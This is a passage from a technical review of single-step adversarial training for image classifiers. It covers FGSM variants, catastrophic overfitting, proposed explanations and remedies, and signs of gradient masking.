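The uniform start made the biggest difference, and the longer gradient step helped only in combination with it. For R+FGSM the standard deviation is larger than the mean, so some of the ten networks must have become fairly robust while others had almost no robustness. The 18.0% from 2017 is well within that spread. (The appendix with these results gives R+FGSM's random step as normal noise times ε/2, without the sign function. That is probably a slip in the formula, since the same appendix describes the starting points as lying on a hypercube.)

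Wong and colleagues also checked the MNIST result with mixed-integer linear programming, an exact but very slow method that does not use gradients. It proved that no change of up to 0.1 could fool a small FGSM-RS network on 96.8% of test digits, compared with 96.7% for a PGD-trained one. Gradient masking cannot produce such a result. The calculation was too slow for changes of up to 0.3 or for larger datasets, so the evidence of robustness on photographs comes from attacks.

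Wong and colleagues compared several starts and step sizes on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. They attacked the trained networks with 50-step PGD from ten random starts.

| Start of the training attack | Gradient step | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (FGSM) | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Perturbation from the previous batch | 8/255 | 86.0% | 42.4% |
| Uniformly random | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
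| Uniformly random | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Uniformly random | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |

The zeros are cases of catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks during single-step training. Robustness rose with the step size up to 10/255 and vanished for steps longer than 11/255.

FGSM-RS closed most, but not all, of the gap between no robustness and PGD training. Wong and colleagues concluded that it is as effective as PGD training, which is true if the comparison is with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017 for a different network under a weaker attack. But when Wong and colleagues trained their own network with seven-step PGD, using the same modern training schedule, it reached 50.7%.

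### Does the random start add variety or shorten the change?

Wong and colleagues attributed their results to the variety of the training examples. FGSM changes each coordinate by −ε or ε, and R+FGSM changes it by −ε, 0 or ε. A network could learn to resist changes of exactly those sizes and stay vulnerable to the sizes in between. A uniform random start would add those intermediate sizes to the training examples. To support this explanation, they attacked a collapsed network with PGD and found that the harmful changes often lay between zero and the limit, whereas on a robust network they were mostly near the limit. The explanation also accounts for the failure at 16/255, because a step of 2ε pushes every coordinate to the limit wherever it started.

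One row of the CIFAR-10 table is hard to reconcile with this account. If the chain of reused perturbations begins at zero, as it does in "free" training, each step of ε followed by clipping changes a pixel by −ε, 0 or ε in total. The exceptions are nearly black or white pixels, where clipping to the valid range can leave other values. The network in that row would therefore have seen hardly any changes between these values, yet it kept 42.4% accuracy under PGD.

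Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this explanation. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on ten-step PGD examples after moving every coordinate of the final perturbation to either −ε or ε. Accuracy under PGD averaged 50.6% over five runs, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training.

Training examples evidently do not have to cover the whole allowed region, contrary to what Wong and colleagues had suggested. But the experiment is weaker evidence about single-step training, because ten gradient steps can find a harmful corner of the region without randomness, and variety might still matter for an attack that uses only one gradient.

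Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed that the random start helps by making the change shorter. FGSM relies on a linear approximation of the loss. For a smooth loss, the next term in the expansion is

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta,$$

where g is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives. The last term is the error that FGSM ignores, and it grows with the square of the Euclidean length ‖δ‖₂. Networks built from ReLUs are not smooth, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion checked this by experiment. They took changes of 8/255 per coordinate and set some of the coordinates back to zero, which shortened the change without altering its largest entry. The error of the linear approximation depended strongly on the length, especially for FGSM changes.

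Their Lemma 1 gives the expected length of an FGSM-RS change. For an image with d coordinates and a gradient step α between 0 and 2ε,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}\varepsilon^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2 - \tfrac{1}{6\varepsilon}\alpha^3}\,.$$

The lemma is easy to check for one coordinate with ε = 8 and α = 10. If the gradient is positive, the step takes the coordinate from a random start between −8 and 8 to a point between 2 and 18. Clipping then moves everything above 8 back to 8, which affects the 62.5% of starts above −2. The other 37.5% end up evenly spread between 2 and 8, with an average square of 28. The overall average square is 0.625 × 64 + 0.375 × 28 = 50.5, and its square root is 7.1. With a budget of 8/255, the root-mean-square change to a coordinate is therefore about 7.1/255 for FGSM-RS and the full 8/255 for FGSM. The calculation assumes that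 the sign of the gradient does not depend on where the coordinate started, which is plausible when there are thousands of coordinates.

With a step of 16/255, the formula gives exactly 8/255, so the change is no shorter than with FGSM. FGSM-RS collapsed at this step size, as both explanations predict.

If length is what matters, plain FGSM with a shorter step should work as well as FGSM-RS. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with FGSM steps of 7/255 and no random step, then tested at 8/255. With early stopping, accuracy under PGD was 45.4%, compared with 45.6% for FGSM-RS and 36.4% for FGSM with steps of 8/255.

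Without early stopping, the run with a step of 7/255 might have collapsed, since by their account plain FGSM works reliably only up to a budget of 6/255. FGSM-RS at 8/255 did not need early stopping. The experiment shows that a shorter step can produce a network as robust as FGSM-RS does, but not that the two methods are equally safe from collapse.

The MNIST results fit the length explanation badly. By the same kind of calculation, R+FGSM's changes have a root-mean-square size of about 0.21 per coordinate, and R+FGSM gave 34.6% robust accuracy. The uniform start with a full step makes longer changes, about 0.24 per coordinate, but gave 86.2%.

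### Failure from 10/255

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also showed that FGSM-RS works only over a narrow range of perturbation sizes. On CIFAR-10, the random start raised the largest perturbation at which FGSM training worked from 6/255 to 9/255. At 10/255, accuracy under PGD was 0%. Early stopping preserved some robustness at larger perturbations, but at 16/255 FGSM-RS with early stopping had a robust accuracy of 22.2%, compared with 30.7% for ten-step PGD training.

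These limits also imply that shorter changes can account for only part of the benefit. At a budget of 9/255, Lemma 1 gives FGSM-RS a change of about 8.0/255 per coordinate, and FGSM-RS still works. Plain FGSM collapses at a budget of 8/255, where its changes are the same size.

The safe range also depends on the network and the data. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that FGSM-RS collapsed to 0% at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 with a wider network. On SVHN, it kept only 0.4% at the same budget with the usual smaller network. Zhao and colleagues' 2026 network also collapsed, so the problem has persisted.

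### N-FGSM: more noise and no clipping

In FGSM-RS, the random start and the gradient step share the same budget. If the budget is 8 and a coordinate starts at 6 with a positive gradient, a step of 10 takes it to 16 and clipping brings it back to 8, so the gradient step moves it by only 2. With a wider random start, clipping would remove even more of the gradient step.

The method N-FGSM, from de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, avoids the conflict by treating the noise as a change to the training image, like a random crop, and not as part of the attack:

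$$x_{\text{aug}} = x + \eta, \quad \eta \sim \text{Uniform}[-k, k]^d,$$

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x_{\text{aug}} + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_{\text{aug}}} L(\theta, x_{\text{aug}}, y)\big).$$

The noise level is usually k = 2ε, and the attack does not clip the result to within ε of the original image. A coordinate can therefore change by up to 3ε during training, although test attacks must still stay within ε. Like FGSM, the training attack needs only one gradient.

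De Jorge and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10, using the same perturbation budget for training and testing. The table gives accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with ten random starts, averaged over three runs.

| Training method | 6/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM-RS | 54.9% | 46.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
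| N-FGSM | 56.6% | 48.1% | 41.6% | 36.4% | 27.7% |
| PGD-10 | 58.9% | 51.3% | 45.0% | 39.9% | 32.2% |

N-FGSM never collapsed in these runs and stayed within five points of PGD training. Its clean accuracy at 8/255 was 80.6%, about the same as PGD training's 80.7% and lower than FGSM-RS's 84.1%. Under AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free attack, N-FGSM was 44.4% accurate at 8/255 and 19.0% at 16/255, so its robustness does not seem to come from gradient masking.

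Results on ImageNet were less consistent. De Jorge and colleagues found that at a budget of 6/255, plain FGSM's robust accuracy collapsed to 0.1%, while FGSM-RS kept 16.5% and N-FGSM 17.1%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had earlier found that FGSM-RS collapsed after three epochs at the same budget, while plain FGSM did not. They had not repeated the run with other random seeds because of the computation required, so chance may explain the difference.

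N-FGSM is hard to reconcile with the length explanation. Its average squared change per coordinate is k²/3 + ε², or 7ε²/3 when k = 2ε. At a budget of 8/255, the root-mean-square change is 12.2/255, compared with 8/255 for FGSM. De Jorge and colleagues also varied the noise and the gradient step separately, and the same formula gives the size of each change. All values except accuracy are in units of 1/255.

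| Noise level k | Gradient step | Root-mean-square change | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8.0 | 0.0% |
| 4 | 8 | 8.3 | 47.9% |
| 4 | 10 | 10.3 | 0.0% |
| 8 | 10 | 11.0 | 49.7% |
| 8 | 12 | 12.9 | 0.0% |
| 16 | 8 | 12.2 | 48.1% |

Adding a little noise made FGSM's perturbation slightly longer and prevented the collapse. With a gradient step of 10, training collapsed with the shorter perturbation but not with the longer one. Longer gradient steps needed more noise to prevent the collapse, regardless of the perturbation's total length.

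The extra length does not explain N-FGSM's success either. FGSM without noise collapsed even with much larger steps, and FGSM-RS trained at 12/255 had 0% accuracy when tested at only 8/255. Noise without a gradient step gave some robustness at small budgets but little at larger ones. Normal noise worked about as well as uniform noise with the same standard deviation.

These results make the idea of variety more plausible again, but in a different form. De Jorge and colleagues measured variety by collecting the changes made to each image over several epochs and counting the independent directions that accounted for 90% of their variation. Before any collapse, N-FGSM's changes were the most varied, followed by PGD's, while FGSM-RS's were only slightly more varied than FGSM's. After FGSM and FGSM-RS collapsed, their changes became more varied than those of either robust method, so variety alone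 does not make a network robust.

Niu and colleagues arrived at nearly the same method as N-FGSM and tested whether other ways of varying the training images would work as well as noise. At ε = 16/255, they combined FGSM training with three standard forms of augmentation, which blank out patches, blend pairs of images or paste parts of one image into another. All three left accuracy under PGD at 0%, while adding noise raised it to 29.4%. Uniform noise of up to ε was too narrow, giving an average of only 16.4%, with large differences between runs.

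Both groups think that noise keeps the loss close to linear around each image, so a single gradient still predicts how the loss will change. Tramèr and colleagues had used a random step to escape misleading peaks that already existed near the image. De Jorge and colleagues argue that training with enough noise stops those peaks from forming. In their plots of the loss around a test image, the surface was smooth after N-FGSM training and badly distorted after FGSM and FGSM-RS had collapsed. Niu and colleagues measured higher gradient alignment with noise but no improvement with the other forms of augmentation. Keeping the loss close to linear would explain why a longer step needs more noise, since the gradient has to be reliable over a greater distance. The evidence is still mostly correlational, because any network that avoids collapse will have a smoother loss than one that has collapsed.

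N-FGSM still needs some tuning. The default settings did not work at 12/255 on SVHN, where de Jorge and colleagues raised the noise level to 3ε, or at 16/255 on CIFAR-10 with a wider network, where they raised it to 4ε. For the wider network on SVHN, they found that a shorter gradient step worked better at the two largest budgets. Robust overfitting also remains a problem. On a longer training schedule at 8/255, robust accuracy peaked at 48.5% and then declined gradually to 36.6%.

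At large perturbation budgets, adding noise can improve robustness more than computing a second gradient. De Jorge and colleagues also trained with two-step PGD, which was slightly better than N-FGSM up to 12/255. At 16/255, two-step PGD averaged only 9.6%, compared with 27.7% for N-FGSM, and its results varied widely between runs.

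## Why one-step training can suddenly collapse

The zeros for FGSM and FGSM-RS come from catastrophic overfitting, in which a network suddenly loses its robustness to many-step attacks but still appears to resist the attack it trains on. Wong and colleagues introduced the term in 2020 and measured the fall in robustness on training images. The network has overfitted to one attack rather than to its training images, and other attacks defeat it even on those images.

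### A collapse at epoch 23

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked a collapse while training a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255. The collapse happened within about one epoch.

| Measurement on test images | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

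Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than under FGSM, so a single step raised the loss nearly as much as many steps did. Afterwards, FGSM attacks did almost no harm to the network. Catastrophic overfitting is the process by which training leads to gradient masking. Vivek and Babu saw the same change in the network's outputs. For about 8,000 updates of FGSM training, the class scores for FGSM examples stayed close to those for many-step examples, and then they diverged.

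The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Wong and colleagues regularly attacked a small batch of training images with PGD and stopped training when accuracy on them dropped. With plain FGSM, this ended training after about two-thirds of the usual time, and the model kept 38.9% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy was only 71.1%, compared with 85.2% for the run that continued and collapsed.

Early stopping also helps against robust overfitting, the gradual decline seen in PGD training, but this seems to be a separate problem from the collapse. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion prevented the collapse and trained for longer, robustness still declined slightly. They also saw the collapse with two-step PGD at larger budgets.

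### Gradient alignment

FGSM finds the worst allowed change if the gradient is the same everywhere within the budget. Gradient alignment measures how close a network comes to this:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big], \quad \eta \sim \text{Uniform}[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^d .$$

The formula takes the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget, then averages it over many images and random points. A value of 1 means that, for each image, the gradient points the same way everywhere within the budget.

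In the one-dimensional example of gradient masking, the slope is positive within 0.5 of the image and negative over the rest of the range from −8 to 8. With a single pixel, the cosine can only be 1 or −1, so the alignment is 1/16 − 15/16, or about −0.88. Real images have thousands of coordinates, and unrelated gradients in that many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the alignment of a collapsed network is close to 0.

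Alignment is high at the start of training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 0.85 in a ResNet-18 with random weights. They also proved that in a one-layer convolutional network with random weights, alignment is at least 0.5 in the limit of many filters and many image patches. FGSM therefore works well at first, and something the network learns later must make it fail.

### One filter can cause the collapse

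To find out what that is, Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network small enough to inspect. The network had one convolutional layer with four filters, which are small grids of weights that the network applies to each patch of the image. They trained it with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 10/255.

After the collapse, one of the four filters resembled a Laplace filter, which detects edges by comparing each pixel with its neighbours and also amplifies noise. Its weights, and the weights applied to its output, had grown much larger than those of the other three. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, close to its value before the collapse.

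The mathematics of a network with a single filter shows how this can happen. The filter multiplies each patch by its weights and adds a constant, and a ReLU sets negative results to zero. A patch contributes to the input gradient only if its result is positive. Let aᵢ be 1 if patch i is active in this sense and 0 if it is not, let a′ᵢ be the same for the image with noise, and let uᵢ be the weight that the network gives to the filter's output on patch i. Then

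$$\cos = \frac{\sum_i u_i^2\, a_i\, a'_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2\, a_i \;\sum_i u_i^2\, a'_i}} .$$

Suppose there are 100 patches and all the uᵢ are equal. An ordinary filter might be active on 50 patches, and noise might swap two of them for two others. The cosine is then 48/50, or 0.96. A Laplace-like filter is active on few patches of a clean image, say 4, because neighbouring pixels are mostly similar. Noise can activate it on about half the patches, say 50, including 2 of the original 4. The cosine is then 2/√(4 × 50), or 0.14.

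Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find particular filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks. He et al. later came close to finding one. In the first layer of a collapsed ResNet-18, they removed the channel (the output of one filter) that varied most across the training images. This lowered accuracy under FGSM from 99.3% to 13.0% but changed clean accuracy by only 0.4 points. In a network that had not collapsed, removing the most variable channel lowered FGSM accuracy by only 2.6 points. When they continued training the collapsed network without that channel, it regained robustness to PGD for some epochs but then collapsed again, so the same fault can evidently develop in other weights.

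### GradAlign

If low gradient alignment makes FGSM fail, penalising it should help. GradAlign, the method that Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed, adds a penalty to the loss on FGSM examples:

$$L(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y) + \lambda\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big].$$

The penalty depends only on the direction of the gradients, so the network cannot lower it just by making them all smaller. It contains gradients with respect to the input, which training has to differentiate again with respect to the weights. This made training about three times as slow as with plain FGSM.

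On CIFAR-10, GradAlign prevented the collapse at every budget up to 16/255, and at 24/255 and 32/255. It still worked when training lasted 200 epochs. At 16/255, it also improved two-step PGD training, which otherwise collapsed.

Later results are mixed. Pan lists GradAlign at 48.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, but when Zhao and colleagues tested it at 16/255, all three runs collapsed to 0% under PGD. The penalty strength or the training schedule might explain the difference, but either way the method needs more care than the 2020 results suggested.

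### Easy features and rising curvature

Low gradient alignment explains why FGSM stops working, but not why training makes the loss so curved. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) looked for a cause by altering the data. They added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image, with a different pattern for each class, so the pattern alone revealed the label. Each pattern changed every pixel value by either +β or −β.

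They then trained with FGSM at 4/255 and 6/255, budgets at which FGSM normally works on CIFAR-10. When β was much smaller than ε, the network did not use the patterns and became about as robust as usual. When β was much larger, the patterns were enough for robust classification, because the attacker could not erase them. But when β was close to ε, robust accuracy fell to zero.

In that middle range, the patterns are useful but not robust enough on their own, so a robust network has to combine them with ordinary image features. PGD-trained networks used both. In one experiment with β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255, an FGSM-trained network also used both until about epoch 8, when it collapsed and relied on the patterns alone.

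Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also measured the curvature of the loss, using the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives. Curvature rose steeply at first under both kinds of training. It then levelled off under PGD but kept rising under FGSM until it was 100 times as high. In a control experiment, they removed the part of each image that overlapped with the patterns, which left the network with nothing to combine. Curvature stayed low, and no tested combination of β and ε caused a collapse.

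They concluded that the collapse happens because the network learns a shortcut. When the network combines easy features with harder ones, the loss becomes more curved, and the curvature eventually makes FGSM ineffective. The training attack then no longer penalizes reliance on easy features, so the network stops using the harder ones. Consistent with this, Wei and colleagues found that after a collapse on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the network had almost completely stopped using features shared between classes.

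Because of the control, this is strong evidence that the data can cause a collapse, but it is weaker evidence about natural images, which have no such patterns. Blurring away the finest detail in CIFAR-10 raised the robust accuracy of FGSM training at 8/255 from 0.0% to 47.0%, close to the 49.7% of PGD training on the same images. At 16/255, robust accuracy remained at 0.0%. Fine detail therefore seems to be part of the cause at 8/255, but other features must matter at 16/255.

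GradAlign and N-FGSM also prevented the collapse on the altered images, although some values of β required stronger settings. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet with added patterns, the masking was so severe that even PGD failed to find the adversarial examples that AutoAttack found.

### The weights drift while the loss stays level

Pan studied the weights instead of the data. In the experiment described earlier, Pan compared an FGSM-trained ResNet-18 with a running average of its weights every 100 batches. The table shows the 100 batches in which the network collapsed.

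| Measurement | Weights before | Weights after | Averaged weights, whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% | 44–46% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% | – |
| Cosine between FGSM and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.75–0.83 |

Clean accuracy rose while robustness disappeared, so someone watching only clean accuracy would have thought training was going well. Checkpoints every 25 batches showed that the steep part of the drop in robustness took only about 75 batches.

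The averaged weights move 0.05% of the way towards the current weights after each update. After 100 updates, the new weights make up only about 5% of the average, so it is not surprising that the average does not collapse at the same time as the weights. Pan examined 11 CIFAR-10 runs from Pan and Yao's benchmark in which the weights had collapsed. In seven of them the average never collapsed within the 100 epochs of training, and in the other four it collapsed between 6 and 24 epochs after the weights. On CIFAR-100 the average eventually collapsed in all nine runs that Pan could check.

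Along the straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss changes by at most 7.5%, but robustness starts to fall steeply 60% to 80% of the way. Pan argues that because the loss is so flat in this direction, random variation between batches can move the weights away from the averaged ones.

The supporting mathematics, which Pan calls informal, is weak. Pan argues that the variance of this drift grows in proportion to the number of updates, T, while the variance of its running average shrinks in proportion to 1/T. These claims cannot both be true of the same random walk, because the variance of its average position is about a third of the variance of its latest position, and both grow with time. This flaw weakens the explanation for the averaged weights' robustness but does not affect the robustness measurements.

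There was some warning before the collapse. In three runs, the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robustness collapsed. Measurements taken once per epoch did not show this drop. Pan also tracked 1,000 held-out images and found that the network tended to lose robustness first on those it had classified by a narrow margin. A second, independent run lost robustness on the images in a similar order.

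After the collapse, accuracy under a three-step attack with steps of 2/255 rose to 86%, although PGD-10 still broke the network. A weak multi-step attack can therefore fail to reveal the collapse, as FGSM does.

### Resetting to the averaged weights

Pan's remedy replaces the drifting weights with their average. After each epoch, the trainer measures accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images. If accuracy is more than eight points below its best value so far, the trainer resets the model to the averaged weights and continues training. It resets at most five times, at least three epochs apart. The eight-point threshold comes from earlier runs, in which accuracy never dipped by more than 6.5 points during healthy training but always dipped by at least 9.6 points in the first bad epoch of a collapse.

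Pan combined this rule with a single-step method that penalises differences between the network's outputs for clean and attacked images. Without the rule, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed and ended at about 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, while all four runs with it finished between 50.2% and 50.6%.

This comparison overstates the effect of the reset. The rule triggered a reset in only one of the four runs. Another run collapsed without the rule but not with it, even though no reset occurred, so something else must have prevented the collapse. Pan notes that merely adding measurements during training changes the sequence of random numbers, and therefore which runs collapse.

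The controls on the run that did need resets are more convincing. When Pan ignored the held-out measurements and reset the weights at epoch 18, the run finished at 49.99%, compared with 50.61% under the rule. The reset therefore rescues the network, and detection only determines when to reset. A fixed reset is no use in practice because nobody knows in advance when a run will collapse, and resetting even slightly late can fail. With a threshold of ten points, the first reset came one epoch later, after the average had begun to deteriorate, and the run ended at 7.9%.

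The rule does little to help plain FGSM training, which reached 38.3% under AutoAttack with it, about the same as the 37.3% in the benchmark, where the trainers simply keep the best averaged weights. Pulling the weights continuously towards their average gave 0.0%. Pan attributes this to a drift that continues in one direction and moves the average with it. That is hard to reconcile with the explanation by random drift, because the run in which Pan measured the collapse also used plain FGSM.

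Pan also notes that, with only four CIFAR-10 runs, the true collapse rate could be as high as 53%, since all four runs would still survive about 5% of the time at that rate. Pan reports one collapse that would not have triggered the rule, because accuracy under PGD-10 stayed at 59% on the held-out images while accuracy under 50-step PGD on the test images fell to 25.6%.

### The collapse as a backdoor

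In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some training images so that the network learns to give a chosen answer whenever the trigger appears. Unlearnable images similarly each carry a faint pattern that matches their label, and the network learns these patterns instead of the image content. In April 2026, Zhao and colleagues proposed that catastrophic overfitting is a weak form of the same effect, in which the trigger is a part of the FGSM change that is typical of the label, as in label leaking.

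The idea builds on work by He and colleagues, whose random-label test showed that a collapsed network can often recover the label an attacker used. They also varied the size of the FGSM step on a test image for a network trained at 16/255. A small step made the network misclassify the image, but a step close to the full budget made it predict whatever label they had used to compute the step.

Zhao and colleagues tested the idea mainly by trying to remove the trigger. They kept a running average of the FGSM changes for each class and penalised the network when new changes resembled the average for their class. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, FGSM-RS training normally ended with 0% accuracy under PGD-10. With the penalty, it ended with 34.0% under PGD-10 and 14.8% under AutoAttack. Zhao and colleagues take this as confirmation that class-wide triggers exist. But penalising the FGSM change also penalises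 the input gradient, which might prevent the collapse in some other way. The printed formula also uses the signs of the gradient, which have zero slope, so the penalty can affect the weights only through some approximation.

They also trained collapsed networks on clean images for one epoch, a standard treatment for backdoors. This restored robustness, but the collapse tended to return when adversarial training resumed. Collapsed networks have a few weights much larger than the average for their layer, and penalising these outliers was a more lasting remedy. It gave 36.2% accuracy under PGD-10 and 15.7% under AutoAttack at 16/255, with no collapse in three runs. An ordinary penalty on all large weights did not work.

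Results with the outlier penalty are also the best evidence for the comparison with unlearnable images. A network trained on such images, with patterns of up to 6/255, classified only 10.1% of clean images correctly without the penalty and 86.5% with it. With patterns of up to 8/255, accuracy with the penalty was only 46.6%, so the similarity seems to hold only for weak patterns.

### SORA and the size of the step

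*SORA* (short for second-order adaptive), a method from mid-2026, also starts from the observation that a collapsed network reacts differently to different step sizes. After FGSM training at 8/255, one collapsed network had high accuracy under FGSM steps of 6/255 but sharply lower accuracy under steps of 2/255. The paper calls this epsilon overfitting, meaning that the network resists steps of about the size it trained on but fails against shorter steps in the same direction.

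The method therefore adjusts the step size to the curvature of the loss. Let g be the gradient at the starting point of the attack and p its sign. Moving by α along p changes the loss by approximately

$$\alpha\|g\|_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\, p^{\top} H\, p ,$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. If the second term is negative, the loss rises, peaks and falls again, and the best step ends at the peak. Computing H would take far too long, but the gradient g′ after a trial step of size α₀ shows how much the slope has changed. Substituting this into the formula gives

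$$\alpha^{*} = \frac{\alpha_0}{1 - v}, \qquad v = \frac{p\cdot g'}{\|g\|_1}.$$

Here v is the fraction of the original slope that remains after the trial step. If v is 1/2, the peak is twice as far from the starting point as the end of the trial step. If v is 1 or more, the loss has no peak ahead, and the method uses its longest allowed step, 2ε.

Training already computes g to make the attack, and it gets g′ with almost no extra computation when it updates the weights. *SORA* sets the next step using a running average of v from earlier batches, so it needs no extra passes through the network. It fixes α₀ at 0.02, or about 5/255. At a budget of 8/255, the step therefore has its maximum size of 16/255 whenever more than about 68% of the slope remains. Each coordinate starts at a random point within the budget and then moves by a random amount between 0 and α*, and the result is not clipped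 to the budget.

The cosine between g and g′, which the paper calls PertAlign, also gives an early warning. In one FGSM run it began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD. Gradient alignment fell at the same time but takes more computation to measure.

On CIFAR-10, *SORA* used the maximum step size for almost all of training, so adapting it could not have contributed much there. Adapting it mattered more on PathMNIST, a medical image dataset where other single-step methods tend to collapse. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

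| Training method | PathMNIST | 100 classes of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 1.9% | 15.5% |
| *SORA* | 35.5% | 18.6% |

All methods used the same settings on every dataset, which favours a method that adjusts itself. However, the paper reports that a search for better settings for the other methods found none that worked well on both PathMNIST and the standard datasets.

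On PathMNIST, removing the method's adaptive step size cut accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.6% to 17.2%, while removing the random step for each coordinate cut it only to 45.4%. This suggests that choosing the right step length matters much more than varying it, although the random start still supplied some variety. The paper instead attributes epsilon overfitting to a lack of variety in the training steps.

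### Which explanations are compatible

In all these accounts, the loss becomes sharply curved near the images, and FGSM then stops finding harmful changes. Epsilon overfitting also fits well with the backdoor account. If the network uses the FGSM change as a clue to the label, a short step may be too small for it to detect but still large enough to fool it, as He and colleagues observed.

The accounts of Pan and of Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues are harder to combine. Pan's account is that the weights drift because the training loss does not constrain them, whereas Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues argue that training pushes the network towards an easy solution. An experiment could distinguish the two by restarting training many times from the same weights, saved shortly before a collapse, with the batches in a different order each time. The restarts should collapse at very different times and in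 different directions if the drift is random, but behave alike if training pushes the weights. Pan's three plain FGSM runs all collapsed between epochs 19 and 21, which looks more like a push, although their shared learning-rate schedule could have set the timing.

Pan's evidence that the training loss stays level also needs checking. The training used softened labels, with 40% of each label's weight spread across the classes, so even a perfect network would have a loss above 1.4. A change of a few percent in the total loss could therefore be a much larger change in the part that training can reduce. Repeating the measurement with ordinary labels would show whether the collapsed weights really offer no advantage.

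Explanations also differ on what the FGSM change does after the collapse. Pan describes it as having no effect, so that the network is in practice training on clean images. In the backdoor account, it helps the network. In He and colleagues' test, the network matched random labels far more often than chance, which would not happen if the change had no effect. Zhao and colleagues' results are mixed. Their collapsed CIFAR-100 network was more accurate on FGSM images (47.4%) than on clean ones (39.4%), so the change must have helped. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was lower on FGSM images (76.6%) than on clean ones (80.8%).

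The network may learn to read the label from the change only after FGSM has stopped working. He and colleagues found that matches with random labels gradually became more common as training continued after the collapse, which suggests that reading the label is a consequence of the collapse. But they tested only once per epoch, and a collapse can take fewer than 100 batches. Running the test every 25 batches would show whether the matches begin before robustness falls, as they should if the trigger causes the collapse.

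It is also unclear whether each class has a single trigger. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that FGSM changes looked like meaningless noise after a collapse. Zhao and colleagues found that the changes for different classes were distinct before the collapse and overlapped almost completely afterwards. They argue that the trigger is a small component hidden in the rest, and leave extracting it to future work. One way to extract it might be to average the FGSM changes over many images of a class and add the result to new images from other classes. If the network then predicts the first class, that class has a shared trigger. If not, the trigger probably differs from image to image, and the penalty on class averages must work for some other reason.

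## Telling real robustness from masked gradients

A successful attack proves that the network is vulnerable on that image, but a failed attack may have missed a harmful change. A better attack can therefore lower a reported robust accuracy but never raise it, so the reported figure is an upper bound on the true one.

Running several attacks tightens the upper bound on robust accuracy, provided the tester counts an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. Suppose two attacks each fool the model on 50 out of 100 images, and both succeed on 30 of the same images. Either attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but together they fool the model on 70 images, which gives 30%.

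### Five warning signs

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner listed five signs of masking in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. None of them should occur if the gradient is useful.

- A one-step attack beats a many-step attack. The many-step attack can correct its course along the way, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck at a small peak in the loss.
- A transfer attack, or another attack without access to the weights, beats a white-box attack. The white-box attacker knows everything the other attacker knows and more, so the extra knowledge must be misleading.
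- Attacks with an unlimited budget fail on some images. An attacker with no limit can replace the whole image, so accuracy should fall to zero.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. Harmful changes are rare among random ones, so a useful gradient should lead to them sooner than 100,000 random guesses.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful. Every change allowed under the smaller budget is still allowed under the larger one.

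These signs mostly concern masking that defeats many-step attacks. In a network that has collapsed during FGSM training, the one-step sign is reversed, and PGD beats FGSM by a wide margin. Other signs can still reveal the masking. In the 2017 transfer results, one-step examples made on other networks fooled the network more often than its own did, and in *SORA*'s collapsed network, short FGSM steps fooled it more often than long ones.

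### Nine defences from 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences in all. Of the seven that relied on masked gradients, they broke six completely and one partially.

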